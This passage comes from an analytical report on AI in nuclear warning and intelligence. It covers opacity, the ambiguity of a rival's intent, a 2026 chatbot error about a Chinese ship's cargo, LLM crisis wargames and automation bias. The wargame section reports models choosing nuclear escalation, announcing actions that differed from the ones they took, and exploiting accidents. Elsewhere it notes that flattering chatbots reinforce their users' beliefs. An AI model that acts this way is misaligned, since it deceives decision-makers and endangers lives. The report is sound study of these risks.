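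The effect of size is encouraging, since the largest model in that experiment is much smaller than the best ones today. But Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness. The two experiments measured different abilities, and neither used military data. It is too early to assume that a better model will also describe itself more truthfully.

### Three ways opacity leads to reticence

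Opacity makes it harder for operators to challenge a warning. Lin describes an automated chain that runs from raw sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation. A leader who received it would technically be in the loop but would have no other information to judge it by. Intelligence assessments can have the same effect more slowly. In remarks in September 2026, Shanahan warned of AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". A year earlier, he had argued that in a crisis there might be no time to ask how AI had influenced the intelligence. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

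An explanation would not always help an operator judge a warning. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data in 1979 would almost certainly have treated the test scenario as a real attack. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would have listed hundreds of missiles on plausible paths, because the false data contained them. A separate view of the sensors, like the one that exposed the error in 1979, is probably more useful to an operator than an explanation of how the model works.

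Engineers depend on explanations more, because they have to prevent the same error from happening again. After the false alarms of 1980, US engineers replaced a chip and redesigned a message, and after the one in 1983, Soviet engineers filtered out reflected sunlight. With a neural network, engineers could add the misjudged event to the training data and retrain, but might not know what had caused the error or which similar events would still cause it. Civil nuclear regulators warn, in a report quoted by the US technology news site MeriTalk, that AI failures could take longer to identify and resolve than failures in traditional systems. Meanwhile, commanders would have to choose between running a warning system with an unexplained fault and switching it off.

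Commanders also have to answer for what their forces do. Fishberg (2025), in *On the Horizon*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the military principle that a commander may delegate authority but never responsibility. He concludes that commanders should not deploy a powerful tool whose risks they cannot fully understand. General Cotton similarly assured Congress in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human "authority and accountability".

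Opacity makes it hard to apply that accountability fairly. If an officer passed on a false warning from a model, investigators might blame the officer for believing it, the contractor for choosing poor training data or the general who approved the system. Fishberg warns that putting a human in the loop can shift too much legal or moral responsibility onto one operator. An officer who expected to take the blame for a model's unexplained mistake would have good reason to oppose using it.

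Opacity worries some Russian and Chinese experts, including Lu Chuanying and the defence ministry researchers cited by SIPRI, but it cannot by itself explain why states hesitate. The Pentagon uses equally opaque models for intelligence analysis with little sign of hesitation. The difference must lie in how much harm an error could do and how soon anyone would notice it.

### When reliability is enough

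Many engineers would say that explanation is the wrong thing to demand, because people rely on plenty of tools they cannot explain, provided the tools work. Lin accepts that statistical explanations are "entirely adequate" for many purposes, although others require knowing the cause. Human judgment is opaque too, so a strict standard of transparency would also disqualify every watch officer. Petrov said he doubted the alarm because a real attack would have involved more missiles, but nobody could confirm that this was what decided him.

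The comparison with people is only partly convincing. A superior can ask an officer what evidence would change their mind, and compare the answer with those of colleagues who have different training and experience. If every command post runs the same model, every copy will make the same mistake on the same data. Armed forces also have long experience of how officers go wrong, and have built their procedures around it.

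The argument from reliability is much stronger, and it succeeds where errors are frequent enough to measure. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 past satellite readings into sunlight reflections and other events, and engineers find 50 mistakes. The error rate is 0.5 per cent. The usual margin of uncertainty is about twice the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the error rate and n the number of readings:

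2 × √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0014

The true rate is therefore probably between 0.36 and 0.64 per cent. An officer who knows this can decide how much weight to give the model's output without knowing how the model produced it, as long as new readings resemble the old ones.

Fishberg sets a higher standard, arguing that testing alone justifies trust only if the tests cover every case or the risk is negligible. This seems too strict for sorting reflections, where a known rate of small mistakes is tolerable, but it suits a judgment that an attack has begun, where no practical trial could measure the error rate.

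Lin separates these cases more practically, using six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. He says a use that meets more of them is more likely to make sense. The table gives approximate judgments of how well three tasks meet these conditions.

| Lin's condition | Flagging a faulty sensor | Finding new silos in photographs | Judging whether an attack has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
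| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | Usually | No |
| Similar commercial uses exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes | Yes, with more photographs | Often not in time |
| The system still works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Only if officers keep separate displays |
| People can limit the worst consequences | Yes | Yes | Only before a launch |

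None of these conditions requires the model to be explainable. When all of them are met, people can discover mistakes and recover from them, so opacity is a weak reason to hesitate. Opacity is a strong reason to hesitate over using AI for attack warning, because a model might make its first serious error on the only occasion that mattered.

Even a measured error rate can mislead, because a model may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a model that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on marks that differed between hospitals. Test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images, so the scores stay high. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two models that accurately recognised glasses in pictures of faces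 but relied on different features, some of them irrelevant. A model that identified missile silos by the style of their fences could likewise do well in tests but miss silos once a rival changed the fences. Engineers would therefore want explanations, even imperfect ones, to decide what to test next.

For some tasks, mathematical proof could reduce the need for explanations or extensive trials. Fishberg compares this to bridge-building. Engineers calculate from the properties of steel and concrete that a design will carry a stated load, then inspect the finished bridge to confirm that it matches the design, rather than piling weight on it to see whether it collapses. Engineers might similarly prove that small amounts of sensor noise could never push a harmless reading over the alarm threshold.

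Fishberg thinks such guarantees are possible for machine learning that processes numerical sensor data, though the methods are new. He does not expect equally strong guarantees for language models that summarise intelligence or recommend actions, because the requirements for those tasks are too subjective to state precisely. A proof also covers only what engineers have specified, and while they can define sensor noise in numbers, they have no formula for whether a government that has just launched five missiles intends to start a nuclear war.

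## Ambiguous evidence and the judgement of a rival's intent

Officers can have an accurate sensor reading and still be unsure what it means. Evidence is ambiguous when it fits more than one explanation, however well analysts process it. This differs from an error like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which better processing might have prevented. After a real missile launch, better processing may show where the missile is going, but the heat of its engine does not show why someone fired it.

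### A research rocket and a missing message

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected it correctly, but it was larger than the rockets scientists usually launched there, and its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Although one missile could hardly have disarmed Russia, Russian officers had long feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploded at high altitude to disable radars and communications.

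Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal linking him to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that the country came anywhere near launching a missile.

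A better classifier might have recognised the rocket, though its unusual size would have made that harder. Norway's message would have identified it before the launch, and matching announced launches with radar tracks requires only an ordinary database. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share warning data, but they never opened it.

### One missile, two possible warheads

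Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander are examples. A satellite that detects one of them taking off sees much the same plume in both cases. In terms of Bayes' rule, the plume is about equally likely under both explanations:

P(this plume, given a nuclear warhead) ÷ P(this plume, given a conventional warhead) ≈ 1

A likelihood ratio of one leaves the starting odds unchanged. A sensor ten times as sharp would measure the plume better, but the ratio would still be about one.

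In 2006 the United States planned to put conventional warheads on some Trident missiles. The plan failed after Congress refused most of the funding, partly because Russia might have mistaken a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

In November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent the United States an automatic notice 30 minutes beforehand. No sensor can determine whether such a missile carries a nuclear warhead. A notice can resolve that ambiguity, but only if the other side believes it, since a government planning a nuclear strike could send the same message.

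AI could be more useful days before a launch. If a state keeps its nuclear warheads in guarded stores, away from the missiles, a model that searches satellite images for convoys leaving those stores could help analysts judge whether a missile is likely to carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It could not help much against a state that stores both kinds of warhead at the same base.

### Why launchers leave their garrison

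When mobile missile launchers leave their garrison, the crews may be on an exercise, their government may be protecting the launchers from an attack it fears, or it may be preparing to fire them. The table gives an invented example set during a crisis. The middle column shows the chance that a government in each position would disperse its launchers in a given week.

| What the government is doing | Chance before the trucks move | Chance it would disperse them | Chance after the trucks move |
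|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as normal, with occasional exercises | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Protecting its forces from a feared attack | 45% | 80% | 84% |
| Preparing to fire | 5% | 90% | 10% |

Seeing the trucks leave nearly rules out an exercise, but it hardly helps analysts with the most important question, which is whether the government is afraid or preparing to fire. A frightened government and an aggressive one would behave almost identically. Fear was nine times as likely as preparation to fire before the trucks moved, and it is still eight times as likely afterwards. These figures already assume that analysts saw every truck, so a model that tracked launchers perfectly could not improve them.

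Other evidence might show whether a rival is planning to attack or fears being attacked. An attacker would probably also prepare its ships and aircraft, while a frightened government would be reacting to something that alarmed it. To identify the cause, analysts need to know what their own side has been doing, but they may not have been told about a secret submarine patrol or cyber operation. A model trained only on pictures of foreign forces would not have that information either.

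### VRYAN, a computer model of the risk of attack

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union's KGB developed a computer model to calculate the danger of an American first strike. The model is now known as VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest public description is an account that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1990 and the government released in 2015.

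The KGB fed the model about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The model produced a single score for the Soviet Union's overall power, with that of the United States fixed at 100. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70, and they regarded 40 as the critical level. The Politburo, the country's ruling committee, received the results every month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

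That number may have been a fair measure of Soviet decline. Any mistake was in the designers' assumption that the United States would become more likely to attack as its lead grew, which meant that a few years of weak Soviet growth could look like a rising danger of war. None of the 40,000 data points tested that assumption. The designers had chosen the weights themselves, and machine learning could not have chosen them better, because there had been no American first strikes to learn from.

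The KGB also sent its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly spied for Britain, later published some of the instructions. Officers were to count the lighted windows of government buildings at night and watch for blood drives. According to Gordievsky, many of his colleagues did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

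An invented example shows how much harm this can do even when every report is true. An officer has a list of 20 signs. Each appears in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks and in 40 per cent of weeks before an attack, independently of the others. In a typical ordinary week the officer will see four of them. Each sign that appears doubles the odds of an attack, so headquarters, hearing only about those four, multiplies the odds by 2⁴, or 16. But each missing sign should lower the odds, because it is missing in 80 per cent of ordinary weeks and only 60 per cent of weeks before an attack. The full calculation is

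2⁴ × (0.6 ÷ 0.8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.16

An attack seems about one-sixth as likely as before based on the complete evidence, but 16 times as likely based on the selected evidence.

Historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders believed any of this, and there is no sign that they ever based a decision to launch on VRYAN's score. VRYAN is still a useful warning for anyone who would ask a language model to search intelligence reports for signs of an attack, because the language model will probably find some. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper that found flattering chatbots give people false confidence and reinforce their existing beliefs. It would be better to also ask the model which expected signs are missing.

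### What AI can find, and what it has to guess

The case for AI in nuclear intelligence is strongest for searching images. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The network cut the time an analyst needed from about 60 hours to 42 minutes, with roughly the same accuracy, 90 per cent.

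Such a model can be useful even if most of what it flags is wrong. If 100 of ten million small squares of satellite imagery contain a missile launcher, a model that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one empty square in 10,000 will produce 90 correct results and about 1,000 false ones. Only 8 per cent of its results are right, much like the alarms of an early-warning sensor. But an analyst can check 1,090 squares and discard the mistakes in a day or two, instead of having to search all ten million.

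Judging what an object means is harder than finding it. In 2021, American researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to find large fields of new missile silos in the deserts of northern China, about 300 silos in all. Some analysts took them as a sign that China was greatly enlarging its arsenal. Others suggested that it might move a few missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to destroy them all. The images fitted both explanations. The Pentagon later reported that China had loaded at least some of the silos, which it must have learned from other evidence, because photographs of closed silos do not show whether there are missiles inside.

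A model can estimate a rival's intent as a human analyst does, by combining evidence from the rival's forces, speeches and past behaviour. An intercepted order might settle the question. But engineers cannot easily train a model to judge intent or measure how well it does so. They can label a photograph of a launcher correctly, but they usually cannot label intent, because governments rarely disclose what they would have done if a crisis had gone differently.

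Armed forces are nevertheless moving from image search to software that writes conclusions. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA-built chatbot that summarises open sources. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said people should treat such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but prone to making things up. By 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their technology on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes the department as aiming, among other things, to "streamline data synthesis" and improve "situational understanding".

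China is interested in the same uses. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found Chinese military patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence products. In one, filed in December 2024, a state defence institute proposed training a military language model on human sources, intercepted signals and imagery together. These applications describe designs that Chinese forces may not be using. One private Chinese company said that in early 2026 it had followed more than 100 American warships by comparing ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American officials doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications, though the intent worried one of them.

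### The Chinese ship

The best-known failure of AI in nuclear intelligence so far happened in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, and CNN revealed it that September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

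The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells CNN's account of a special operations analyst who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified data and open sources and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The report looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate.

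American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off.

Accounts differ slightly on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. But in the passage of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), that analyst wrote the report and officials found the mistake. The Maritime Executive does not explain what made them look again. This matters because the discovery would be reassuring only if it came from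 a routine check rather than luck.

The story rests on anonymous sources, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about what might have followed a boarding that never took place, but an armed boarding of a Chinese vessel on false grounds would have been a serious confrontation between two nuclear-armed states.

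CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the nuclear connection. Or the manifest may have listed something with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps or special steel, and the chatbot reported an ambiguous item as a definite finding. The second error would be more worrying, because checking that the item was on the manifest would not have exposed it.

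People also misjudge ambiguous evidence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies knew the exact dimensions and alloy of some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly believed they were for artillery rockets. The majority view still helped to make the case for invading Iraq, but the agencies' joint assessment included the specialists' dissent, so any official who read it could see that experts disagreed. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, the reader sees no disagreement.

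CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators named Special Operations Command Pacific as the source of the ship report. They also cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The material they released does not independently establish either failure.

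### Fabricated evidence

People can also fabricate evidence of intent, and they do not need AI to do it. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, did not check the story and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry had to answer that the story was fictitious.

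AI makes fabricated evidence more convincing. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a faked video showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It spread widely online, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. A fake order to disperse missiles would be more dangerous, particularly if it appeared just as satellites detected real trucks leaving their garrison.

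Fabrications are aimed at judgements of what the other government wants, which sensors cannot measure. They are unlikely to fool a missile-warning satellite, but they could reach analysts through the analysts' own software. The chatbot in the ship case drew on open sources as well as classified ones, and a model that gathers material from the internet may pick up a forgery, summarise it in sober prose and leave out the details that would have made a reader suspicious. Once people know that fabricated videos exist, they may also dismiss a genuine one, including a message meant to calm a crisis.

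Governments can check a suspicious video by asking the other side. Hotlines exist for this, and a direct denial from a known official is hard to forge. The official might lie, but the answer would still come from the rival government rather than from a forger.

### Language models in simulated crises

If analysts use language models to interpret a rival's behaviour, it matters how the models reason about crises. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive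 than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it is not evidence about nuclear use.

The most detailed recent games are in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached three of the higher levels of escalation.

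| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure does not measure nuclear use. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because a random accident in the simulation replaced its chosen action, which was already close to all-out war, with a more extreme one. No model made even a small concession when it was losing.

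The accidents in Payne's games are a good test of ambiguity, because only the side that had an accident knew it was unintended. The opponent could not distinguish it from a deliberate escalation. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

The games also show that an accurate reading of a rival's past behaviour can lead to a wrong forecast. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it had often threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini predicted a large conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. Its earlier restraint was consistent with a leader who would never use nuclear weapons, but also with one who had not yet needed to.

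These percentages are imprecise because each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when a model played itself. Claude's 86 per cent represents 12 appearances and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent represents nine. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 57 to 98 per cent for Claude and from 35 to 87 per cent for GPT-5.2, overlapping so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects.

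Later work used far more questions and no opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country each model advised and some of the wording. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

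Part of the gap between 1.9 per cent and Payne's figures arises because the first is a rate per turn and Payne's are rates per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of such games (1 − 0.981¹⁶). The rest of the gap probably comes from opponents who hit back, deadlines and Payne's rule that one side had to win. The models also differed.

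Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, which may be their most useful finding for intelligence work. An analyst who asks only once cannot tell how much the answers vary. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This might reflect North Korea's position accurately or merely repeat how people write about it, and the experiment could not establish which. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

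The experiments suggest that, given ambiguous evidence about a rival, current models can produce fluent and confident interpretations that change with the wording, the deadline or from one run to the next. They do not predict what a government would do with AI in a real crisis. No government has announced that it would let a language model choose between surrender and nuclear war, and a model that knows only a few paragraphs about an imaginary conflict is not in the position of a president with advisers. Payne had models play only each other, so his games do not show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

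### Why intelligence agencies accept the risk

Governments that hesitate to let AI judge a missile warning will let it help judge a cargo of suspected nuclear components. The main reason is probably that there is more time to catch a mistake. Most intelligence errors do no harm for hours or weeks, and somebody may correct them before anyone acts. In the ship case, officials still had time to go back to the underlying data after the aircraft had taken off. A president with about seven minutes to decide could not send a missile warning back to be checked.

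Agencies also collect more than people can read, so they miss things even without AI. They fear falling behind rivals as well. CNN reported that American officials believe they must keep up in case they one day have to fight China. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Supervision has lagged. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February.

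Using AI to search images is reasonable because analysts can quickly check what the model flags. Using it to write conclusions about what a rival is doing or intends is much harder to justify, because checking those conclusions can take as long as writing them, and a busy analyst may skip the check.

Such errors also affect early warning. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack was one in a thousand before any alarm, and 9 per cent after one sensor raised an alarm and the other stayed silent. If a false assessment had already persuaded officers that the starting chance was one in a hundred, the same readings would lead them to put the chance of attack at 50 per cent. This would happen even if every sensor worked as designed and a rule kept AI out of the warning centre.

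A chatbot's error would be harder to find if several agencies repeated it. Three assessments that relied on the same chatbot answer would look like three independent sources in agreement. To discover the shared source, an officer would have to trace each statement back to the photograph, intercept or manifest it came from, which would be possible only if the analysts had recorded it.

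## How people use machine warnings

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. Petrov noticed such an error in 1983, but in 2026 an analyst passed on a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo without noticing it. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, and have found that people often fail to check a machine even when they could easily do so.

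### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. A warning officer might overlook a faint radar track because no alert appeared. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which people follow the machine against better evidence. An officer might report an attack because the machine flagged one, even though satellites and radars had not detected it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

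In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event needed a response. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

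When the aid gave no warning, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it every time. Students could have caught each mistake by checking the map or gauges.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Yet their doubts did not lead them to check it when they needed to. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

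The aid still improved the average result. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That gain would justify using the aid in many jobs, but in nuclear warning one rare mistake could matter more than thousands of correct responses.

The students, like warning officers, watched several displays for occasional events, but they had little training, nothing serious was at stake, and the aid failed far more often than a warning system should. A more reliable system could make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be badly prepared for the first mistake of a model that had been right for ten years.

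Professional experience does not remove the bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in simulated flights also made such errors. The pilots were likely to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. After a false alarm, an officer might sincerely tell investigators that a second display had confirmed the attack when it had shown nothing.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air and missile defence system engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes what he and other US Army researchers found when a general asked them to explain the losses.

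In the first case, Patriot's computer mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the system fired on it. Commanders then wanted a "second look" before the system fired again. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready, and it destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The commanders had added a human step before firing, but the officer did not realise, or had forgotten, that ordering the launchers to ready would let the system fire.

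Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misidentify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this, so they had little reason to watch for it. They practised fixed routines, in a culture that Hawley describes as "trusting the system without question". He places much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise looks for the causes in how the armed forces buy and develop software.

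Patriot's manufacturer said the system had a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The override existed in 2003 but did not save either aircraft. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, later concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Patriot case is probably the evidence on automation bias that comes closest to nuclear warning. The crews had to judge radar tracks in wartime, and the general who requested the study described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. But Patriot crews controlled weapons directly, whereas warning officers send a report to people who can question it. Eleven engagements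 are also too few to give a reliable error rate. Two errors in 11 is 18 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

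### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

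People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with slightly more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people with a little knowledge believe they understand AI before they have learned how it fails. If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course could increase their reliance on AI, and only longer training would reduce it.

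These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so many of them may have been sensible to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9 per cent. Among only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

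Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was no reason to switch. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem not to have excluded the rounds in which the cadet already agreed.

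Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real AI targeting system, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found strong aversion to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. But Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) cites press reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the targeting system Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The experiment and the press reports could still both be partly right, since people may be more careful in an experiment than after weeks of approving targets under orders.

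The Israeli result suggests that people might grow more cautious about AI as the possible harm increases, and a mistaken nuclear launch would do the most harm. This may apply more to a president than to a warning officer, whose report only starts a conference. The officer might reasonably decide that passing on a doubtful alert is safer than holding it back.

Asking officers whether they trust AI does not show how they would use it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and came under international oversight. These conditions are sensible, but officers who hold them might still follow a mistaken warning, as the students in Skitka's study followed their aid's mistakes despite sensible doubts about it.

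The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) came closer to the nuclear setting with a workshop that simulated a crisis and gave participants uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A workshop can help to identify problems but cannot establish how often they would occur among trained crews. None of these experiments tested serving missile-warning officers.

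### Overconfidence, the trust gap and calibration

Horowitz explains both overtrust and distrust with a model of how users' beliefs about a technology change over time. In the first stage, hype leads people to believe the technology works better than it does, which causes automation bias. Accidents and disappointment then lower their expectations while engineers continue to improve the technology. This can produce a trust gap, in which the technology works better than its users believe. With enough knowledge and experience, users reach calibration, meaning their expectations match its performance.

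He gives a historical example of a trust gap from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Their caution probably made the army less effective. He also cites research from almost a decade ago in which soldiers preferred air support from a piloted aircraft to support from a drone with the same capabilities.

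The table applies the three stages to a warning centre.

| Stage | When the system raises an alarm | When the system reports no attack | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Officers accept it too readily | Officers stop looking for other signs | Acting on a false alarm or missing a real attack |
| Trust gap | Officers doubt it even when it is right | Officers give its reassurance too little weight | Losing time, or failing to recognise another system's false alarm |
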